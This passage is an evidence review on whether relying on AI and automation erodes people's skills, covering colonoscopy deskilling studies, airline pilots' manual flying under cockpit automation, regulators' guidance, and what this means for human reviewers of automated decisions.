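Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment, summarised by Tsipursky, with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics without AI, some with a chatbot that would supply answers, and some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127 per cent higher. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI,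 the chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse and the tutor group scored about the same.

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools a great success. An agency that measures its staff only while the AI is running could make the same mistake. The tutor's result is more encouraging, since it suggests that a tool can give substantial help without eroding people's skills. But the students' better practice scores with the tutor didn't lead to better exam results.

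Some people seem to keep what they learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and newer and weaker agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement, and the less experienced ones seemed to have adopted the habits of the best. Tsipursky tentatively suggests that the agents learned because they adapted each suggestion and then saw how the customer reacted, whereas a pupil can copy out a solution without thinking. That fits the feedback condition well, but reviewers get much less of this kind of feedback than people who talk to customers all day.

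Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that people have worried about earlier tools too. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. An analysis of more than 400,000 older adults linked everyday use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Margondai and colleagues also warn that the essay-writing study that found reduced brain connectivity had only 54 participants and has since drawn published criticism of its analysis.

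The evidence on older adults is about general mental health rather than any particular skill, and people whose minds are still sharp may use more technology. The calculator studies are a better comparison. Students with calculators still had to work out which sum to do. A caseworker whose software adds up a claimant's income is in much the same position, but one whose software decides whether the claimant is disabled is not. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may differ from earlier tools because it composes the answer as well as doing the arithmetic, but they describe this as a hypothesis.

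None of these trials tested experienced reviewers. The pupils and engineers were learning something new, so their results bear on never-skilling. They give some reason to fear that a recruit who learns casework while working with AI will be poor at spotting its mistakes, but they provide very little evidence about skill decay in someone who learned the job ten years earlier. To study that decay, researchers have to find people whose work has already changed, as they have with colonoscopy and flying.

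Lenharo describes one such group outside medicine and aviation. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues studied accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks. These accountants are closer to reviewers than schoolchildren are, but they had forgotten how to do the work. An accountant who can no longer prepare a set of figures might still notice when one looks wrong.

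## What has happened to doctors' unaided skill once AI joined the work?

To test whether AI erodes an experienced person's skill, researchers need a job whose results were already being measured before the AI arrived, such as colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and, while drawing it back, looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics record how often each doctor finds at least one. This adenoma detection rate is a standard measure of quality because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some clinics now use software that analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. They can also switch it off to measure how well the doctor does alone.

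### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made this comparison at four Polish clinics that were taking part in a larger trial of the software. The clinics installed it in late November and December 2021. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether an examination used AI, and the equipment switched on or off automatically. The main analysis compared only examinations without AI, from roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the tool.

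Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of falls that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 10.5 points. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

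The rate fell at all four clinics, but very unevenly. Budzyń and colleagues give each clinic's results for the first period and for both periods together, so the later results follow by subtraction:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
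| Centre 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The result doesn't depend on Centre 3 alone, since the rate at the other three clinics together fell from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent. But the clinics and doctors that started highest lost the most. The five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that weaker performers had less to lose. They also acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the best clinics. A group that does unusually well in one period has often been partly lucky, so it will tend to do worse in the next even if nothing else changes.

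### Could something other than AI explain the fall?

The study had no comparison group of clinics that did not use AI, so other changes that winter might have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

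The patients in the second period were also younger (median age 59, down from 62) and more often men (45 per cent, up from 38). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. Statistical adjustment can account for both if patients of the same age and sex were otherwise alike in the two periods. That is hard to check, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

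In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks that some of the difference between the groups probably remained after the adjustment. She adds that the paper does not describe in detail how the researchers selected the patients. The figures give her doubt some support, because each clinic contributed between 197 and 201 examinations to the first period, which is oddly regular if the researchers included every eligible patient.

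Zhou also points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends drawing the camera back and looking for growths. There were many more patients in the second period, so the doctors may have hurried and missed growths, which would have lowered detection for reasons unrelated to AI. But the clinics may equally have added sessions and kept each examination as long as before. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing times among their study's limitations.

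With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 per cent. This is lower than the rate they had achieved alone before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the later patients could have had fewer adenomas, the doctors could have been rushed, or they could have become less attentive and the software made up only part of the loss.

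Margondai and colleagues report another criticism, from Ahmad, that two secondary results, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not significantly decline, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. The point about adenomas per examination is weak, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071).

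The second half is stronger, because the figure for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But the doctors found only about 90 of these, so the study could have missed a substantial change. A doctor whose attention slips would probably overlook small, flat growths before large ones. The result is mildly reassuring for patients, but it doesn't show that the doctors were searching as well as before.

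The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field needed high-quality trials to establish whether the effect was real. The study had assigned patients to AI at random, but every doctor worked with it. A better test would randomly assign doctors or clinics to work with or without AI, then measure everyone with the software off. The Polish study shows that unaided detection fell soon after AI arrived, which is a reason to run that trial, but it can't establish the cause.

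### A lapse of attention or a loss of skill?

Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors with nearly three decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They still performed every examination themselves, and nearly half of those in the second period were without the software. The studies of forgetting that Arthur and Tatel analysed involved people who had stopped practising, and even they usually lost complex skills from real work more slowly than this.

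Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to a machine's support may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argued in a letter that doctors who use the software may wait for its marks when they should be searching the bowel systematically. If the habit persists on days without AI, doctors will detect less even though they still know what to look for.

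Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the automation is absent or misleading. The Polish study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention, so it can't confirm that reallocation took place. If the doctors had become better at exposing the bowel lining, that should also have helped them on days without AI, but they found less on those days.

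It matters for review rights whether the doctors lost attention or skill. An employer could probably restore attention fairly quickly by switching the software off or warning staff about its errors, but lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

The critics worry mainly about people who give up ordinary cases altogether. The Polish doctors kept handling ordinary cases alongside AI, so their position is closer to that of a caseworker who sees the machine's suggestion before deciding. If the effect is real, an agency whose staff handle routine files with AI assistance can't assume that they will perform as well without it. The study provides no estimate of how much skill a caseworker would lose after several years without deciding a claim.

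### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics had removed it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between them. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The main measure was the proportion of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

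| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23, so the data are consistent with a drop almost as large as the Polish one, though no drop at all fits them better.

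Pedersen and colleagues attribute the different result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the Norwegian team, was also a senior author of the Polish study, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the different results.

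The Norwegian doctors may also have had less reason to depend on the software, because the experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. Doctors who mostly ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The wider evidence on the software's benefit is also mixed. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without, but a trial in everyday practice at her own hospital, Stanford, found no benefit.

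Budzyń and colleagues think their result could explain part of this disagreement. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate the software's benefit. Zhou replies that one would first have to check, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had been using it at other times.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that the harm occurs only while doctors are using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors at a Yokohama hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room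 and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

These doctors were in much the same position as the Polish ones, and for much longer, yet their unaided detection held up. But three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and ordinary learning could hide a loss caused by AI. The Polish researchers chose a short window partly to avoid this problem.

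Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, report that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas, and about twice as many invasive cancers, in the patients they examined without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. They also warn that because AI mostly adds very small adenomas to the count, a clinic's detection rate may become a poorer guide to how well it prevents cancer.

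The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few cancers (31 without AI and 16 with it) and that they averaged about 20 millimetres across. Cancers that large are too big for the software to make much difference, so the team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. This is plausible, but it also weakens the reassuring result, because the comparison between rooms relies on the same matching. The team accepts that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have so far differed too much to support firm conclusions.

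### Do trainees fail to learn?

All of these doctors could already do the work. The evidence on never-skilling concerns people who learn with AI from the start, and in the most direct study, doctors who trained with AI later found more lesions unaided than doctors who had trained without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors in Poland, three who had trained with the software and three without. Each had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then performed alone, without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5 against 7.1 per cent).

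This result is less certain than the total of 6,000 patients makes it look, because the study compares three doctors with three others. One unusually careful doctor in the first group could account for much of the gap, and nobody assigned the six at random. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. Those doctors did take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although this time was missing for 38 per cent of examinations.

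The explanation fits what Kahneman and Klein wrote about feedback. A trainee performs the whole examination herself. If she passes over a growth, a box appears around it within seconds, and the laboratory later reports on the tissue she removes. A recruit in a benefits office whose software decides the claims gets neither the practice nor the correction. The Kraków result supports using AI to teach people who still do the work, but has little bearing on an office where newcomers no longer do it.

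The less experienced Norwegian doctors kept less of their gains. Their detection rate rose with AI and stayed somewhat above its starting point afterwards. But almost none of that improvement remained once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03). The researchers had expected the improvement to last. Some of these doctors performed very few examinations in the final phase, one only 14.

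Most trials with trainees don't address the question, because they measure trainees only while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, for example, pools randomised trials that compared examinations with and without the software. It can show that beginners do better with the software, but not how well they perform without it after a year of use.

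Outside colonoscopy, doctors have written a great deal about the danger of deskilling but measured very little of it. For *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues searched three databases of papers for evidence of both skill decay and never-skilling, the second of which they call "upskilling inhibition".

Natali and colleagues' systematic search found 22 papers. Six reported interviews about what people expected AI to do to medical work, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual analyses, essays or opinion pieces. By the review's own classification, none tested whether doctors or trainees had become worse at anything. The papers raised 17 separate concerns about deskilling and disagreed on whether excessive reliance on AI was its cause or its result. All three papers on radiology were interview studies, and the one on pathology was a conceptual review. The search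 appears to have preceded the Polish study. The review is evidence of what doctors fear, but not of how often deskilling happens.

More recent reviews have not changed the picture much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and says the concern comes from other kinds of imaging and from general theory about people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked specialists in lung procedures how they perceived the risk. They may be right, but people often judge their own decline poorly.

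### How much ordinary work does the skill require?

The colonoscopy studies didn't take ordinary work away from anyone, so they can't show how much of it a doctor needs. Research on training gives part of the answer. Pedersen and colleagues cite one study in which trainees' detection improved once they had done more than 140 supervised colonoscopies, and another in which detection stopped changing after the first 300. They also cite thresholds of 325 examinations in men and 539 in women for adequate detection. Learning to spot adenomas therefore seems to take a few hundred cases.

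Experience beyond that point may add little. In the Polish data, years since graduation were not clearly related to detection. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps than the experienced ones in every phase, although they may have overestimated the polyps' size. For the critics' second premise, this is evidence that people acquire the skill through ordinary cases but don't get steadily better with thousands more. Those later cases may still keep the skill from fading, but only a study of doctors who stopped doing them could show whether they do.

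Mammogram readers are in some ways closer to reviewers, because they judge a finished image without having to operate an instrument as they do so. They also read a very large number of examinations. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* recruited 22 accredited readers from the British screening programme, who read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year, with an average of 6,000. Only one of them had used AI before, so these are the volumes of readers who routinely worked without it.

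One reason for such volumes is that most women who attend screening don't have cancer. If eight in every thousand do, a reader with 2,300 examinations a year will encounter about 18 cancers, and one with 15,000 will encounter 120. The first reader sees plenty of normal images but has few chances to practise recognising cancer.

Comparing the accuracy of high-volume and low-volume readers gives limited evidence for setting a minimum yearly volume. Practice may make busy readers more accurate, or clinics may give more work to readers who are already good, while weaker ones read less or leave. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the volume of the same readers and test them before and after. Figures like the British ones show a screening programme what working readers do, but not how accurate those readers would be at 500 examinations a year.

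## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' ability to take over?

Airline pilots offer a better test of how practice affects skill than mammogram readers. Some land an aircraft sixteen times a month and others only two or three, depending largely on the routes they fly. Researchers can put all of them in a simulator, switch off the automation and measure how closely they follow the correct path.

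Pilots are in a similar position to reviewers. Computers do most of the flying while the pilot watches, ready to take over if the computers fail or meet a situation they can't handle. Both pilots and reviewers keep their jobs partly because the machine will sometimes be wrong, and the more the machine does, the less ordinary work they have to practise on.

A pilot may have only seconds to act, and flying by hand is partly a physical skill. A reviewer has a file, can look up the rules and can ask a colleague, so she can make up for some lost skill by taking her time. But she will probably find it harder than a pilot to notice the loss and correct it, because she may never hear that she upheld a wrong decision, whereas a pilot's instruments show at once when the aircraft drifts.

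### Recent practice and long experience

For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots from one airline who had just passed their regular licence check. Each flew an approach in a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, and without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The cloud was too low for a landing, so they had to abandon the approach and climb away. Ebbatson and three colleagues published a journal article on the relationship between recent flying and manual handling in 2010.

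An examiner judged that 78 per cent of the pilots handled the aircraft to the standard the airline wanted, and that the other 22 per cent were tolerable but notably weaker. All of them had passed the check, so a pass showed only that a pilot was above the minimum. A certificate for reviewers would have the same limitation.

Ebbatson found no significant relationship between pilots' total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, and any measure of their performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed on a simulated approach. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice was associated with about a fifth of the variation in how steadily pilots held their airspeed. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, and some of the other links with recent practice were weak enough that they could be due to chance.

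Ebbatson couldn't establish why some pilots practised more than others. They had flown between none and ten approaches by hand in the month, and three on average. Routes, seniority and weather all affect the number, but so may a pilot's own attitude. Pilots told him they were in a "catch 22" because switching off the automation adds to their workload and the risk of straying outside the limits, but leaving it on lets their skills fade. If the better pilots choose to fly by hand more often, practice will look more useful than it is.

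*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose amount of practice depended mainly on their fleet. A European airline's rostering department randomly picked 126 pilots from its short-haul Airbus A320 and long-haul A340 fleets. Each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director.

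Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot*. The short-haul pilots had each made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots two or three. The long-haul pilots had more total experience, averaging roughly 11,200 hours against 6,800, but the short-haul pilots followed the ideal path more closely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school.

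Every short-haul pilot flew one type of aircraft and every long-haul pilot another, so the aircraft could explain part of the difference. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge the problem but assume that pilots can control both with similar precision. The long-haul pilots were also six or seven years older at each rank. The result is more convincing because Ebbatson also found a link with recent practice among pilots who all flew the same type.

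The long-haul pilots made enough landings to satisfy the American rule, described by Gan and Gan, that airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. People can evidently meet such a minimum and still perform worse than colleagues who practise more.

The pilots' results suggest that long experience does not protect the finer part of a skill, even in people who are still working. That is a problem for an agency that expects overlearning to keep its veterans capable for years. But the difference was in precision, and the weaker pilots in Ebbatson's study still flew well enough to keep their licences.

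### Steering and thinking

Precise steering is the part of a pilot's job that least resembles reviewing. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

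Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped working but had left much of the flying to computers. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator at NASA.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised with all the automation off at least sometimes. The group still steered well without it. On the way to the airport, flying without the autopilot or flight director, they missed only one of 48 course instructions and seven of 48 speed instructions. With the autopilot flying, they missed no course instructions and four speed instructions.

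The pilots did worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. All but one could tune the radio correctly, but four failed to set the final course on their chart. Three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot avoided all the errors the researchers described.

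Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still knew how to work the equipment. The serious errors came when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping track of all this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

Another part of the experiment was closer to reviewing. The researchers made an instrument give false readings and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots, who had to realise for themselves that something was wrong.

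| False reading | Pilots who mentioned a problem (of 16) | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who went off course or close to a stall | Pilots who identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| Heading | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was odd, but many did not investigate. The five who failed to check the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed test, no instrument gave a reliable speed, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they solved the problem. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by noticing a strange figure in a file but not checking the document it came from.

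Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings at their airline did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, an agency that trained its reviewers on a fixed set of planted errors could teach them to recognise only those errors.

The experiment also provides some evidence on whether supervising a machine counts as practice. Airlines expect pilots to check the computer's work, for example by roughly calculating for themselves when to start descending. If this kept their minds on the flight, their navigation skills should have held up reasonably well.

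About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have lost the habit of following the flight closely.

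With only 16 pilots, a few inattentive people could have produced most of that pattern. A daydreaming pilot may also make mistakes without having lost any skill, the same difficulty that arose with the Polish colonoscopy doctors. And since nobody tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But their results match the 1971 experiment, which did have a baseline, and the pattern is bad for reviewers, who depend almost entirely on the kind of thinking that held up worst.

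### What accidents can add

The airspeed test resembled a real emergency. In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the French investigators' 2012 report, together with American reports on two other crashes, as evidence that crews flew poorly by hand because they had too little recent practice and training.

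That description covers three accidents, but the two American ones were more complicated than it suggests. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) summarises the official findings on both. The crew of Asiana flight 214, which crashed short of a runway at San Francisco in 2013, did not properly understand the automation and let the airspeed fall because they were not monitoring it properly. After the Colgan Air crash of 2009, investigators concluded that pilots needed specific training in active monitoring.

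The description also does not distinguish a lack of practice from a lack of training, although a pilot who was never trained for the situation had no skill to lose. An accident inquiry can show that a crew could not cope, but to show that automation was the reason, investigators would also need to know how well the same crew would have coped without years of automated flying.

Puentes's master's thesis, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, used a much larger source, the incident reports that pilots voluntarily send to NASA. It examined landings flown by hand after an unstable approach and found no significant difference between reports from older aircraft and those from highly automated ones. This evidence is weak because pilots choose what to report, but it is a reason not to assume that lower simulator scores mean more trouble on real flights.

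### Advice without measurement

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, issued non-binding advice that airlines let their pilots fly by hand more often. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) cited an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors, and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce a pilot's skills. It encouraged airlines to include hand flying in training and ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low.

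That September, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members came from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and a pilots' union, issued 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to the Inspector General's summary, the group attributed the increase in handling errors to weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills, and wanted the FAA to develop standards giving pilots opportunities to practise. The group also reported that the accident rate was the lowest ever, and that better cockpit systems had contributed significantly. Pilots may therefore have lost some skill even as flying became safer.

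The Inspector General's auditors concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. A rule can therefore permit practice that almost never takes place. An agency could easily do the same by telling its officers to decide claims unaided whenever the backlog allows.

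Official checks did not make up for the lack of manual flying practice either. A pilot who carries out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

The FAA could not rely on pilots' own accounts either. The auditors cited Michael Gillen's study of 30 experienced American airline pilots, published by the Flight Safety Foundation. Four in five said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill. Flying on basic instruments, they scored below the standard for an airline licence on every manoeuvre. In Ebbatson's study, 77 per cent of pilots thought automation had weakened their skills, so pilots may know they have got worse and still overrate their remaining skill.

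The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough training to keep up their manual flying skills. The FAA agreed, but said that a training rule it had issued in 2013 already addressed this. The rule adds simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures and in the loss of reliable airspeed. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the rule would be enough, and left the recommendation open.

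The FAA issued much longer guidance in November 2022, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its own advice in June 2025. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) repeats that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skills, but is more cautious than the American guidance about practising on passenger flights. EASA wants airlines to consider the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and to use flight data to monitor whether hand flying leads to larger or more frequent deviations.

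An agency that let its officers practise on real claims would face the same trade-off, because some of their mistakes would affect real claimants. Unlike an airline, it could have a colleague check an officer's decision before it goes out. But it would have to start recording which decisions its officers made without help, whereas aircraft already record how each flight was flown.

EASA's advice is still voluntary, and the agency decided the safety concern did not justify a mandatory directive. EASA reports that European airlines' policies range from encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain height to requiring full automation except during take-off and landing.

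## Do judges and case officers lose skill when routine decisions are automated?

Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots with the automation switched off, but nobody appears to have done the same with judges or case officers. There is no simulator for these jobs, and probably few offices record how accurate their staff are before installing software. There is therefore no direct measurement of skill decay among judges or case officers, and most of the indirect evidence comes from research on other questions.

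Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the missing measurement a name, the skilling effect. Imagine two groups of officers who decide the same kind of case. One group has had an algorithm's advice on every case up to some date and then loses it, while the other has never had any. The skilling effect is the average difference between their results once neither has the advice. In symbols, for N officers:

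λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0) − Yᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)]

Yᵢₜ is the outcome of the case that officer i decides at time t. The ones and zeros record whether she had the tool's advice on each case up to and including that one. If a higher Y is better, a negative λ means that officers who have used the tool do worse without it than officers who never had it.

To estimate any loss of skill, researchers have to deliberately take the tool away from some people. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have it throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered dates. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of a tool. In a common design, the same person sees the advice on some cases and not on others. Researchers who use this design have to assume that advice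 on earlier cases doesn't affect how she decides later ones alone, which the critics dispute.

A well-known courtroom trial followed a single American judge, who saw a risk score for some arrested people and not for others when deciding whether to release them before trial. According to Wang and Baiocchi, neither of the two main analyses used methods that account for the judge's repeated exposure to the scores. One of the research teams tested whether seeing a score in one case affected later decisions. It found no sign of this, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

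Reviews of the wider literature have the same gap. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues reviewed the field evidence that people become less capable without the machine. They listed the contested Polish colonoscopy study, the example of aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* covers 21 studies of public administration, but it is about how much discretion officials keep when software enters their work. Officials can lose either their discretion or the skill to use it well without losing the other.

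### Does experience make adjudicators better?

If adjudicators don't improve by deciding cases, they have little skill to lose when AI takes those cases over. *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008), an often-cited study by David Schwartz, examined American judges who interpret patents. A judge in a patent dispute usually has to decide what the patent's wording covers, and a specialist appeal court often disagrees. Schwartz found little sign that judges with more experience of these rulings were reversed less often.

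The result on patent reversals is good evidence that occasional practice with slow feedback doesn't teach people much. A judge may hear only a few patent disputes in a career and wait years to learn what the appeal court thinks. If the appeal judges disagree among themselves, there may be no stable answer for her to learn. Reversals also come only from cases that somebody appealed. The result is worrying for a reviewer who hears one contested case a month, but it is weaker evidence about an officer who decides forty similar claims a week, so the usual reading, that practice adds little, may be too broad.

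Bail is closer to routine casework. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), Arnold, Dobbie and Yang studied defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom judges had narrowly decided to release. If a judge applies the same standard to everyone, black and white defendants at this borderline should be rearrested at about the same rate. The white defendants were rearrested at a higher rate, which implies that judges held black defendants to a stricter standard. The bias was greater among inexperienced judges and among those who heard bail cases part-time.

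Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think the judges were making biased predictions and were not necessarily hostile to black defendants, and practice could plausibly correct a mistaken prediction. The part-time judges are also the closest this literature comes to reviewers who rarely see an ordinary case. But the study did not change how much practice anyone got. The experienced judges are the ones who stayed in the job, and part-time judges may differ from full-time ones in other ways. A judge can also be less biased than her colleagues without being more accurate overall.

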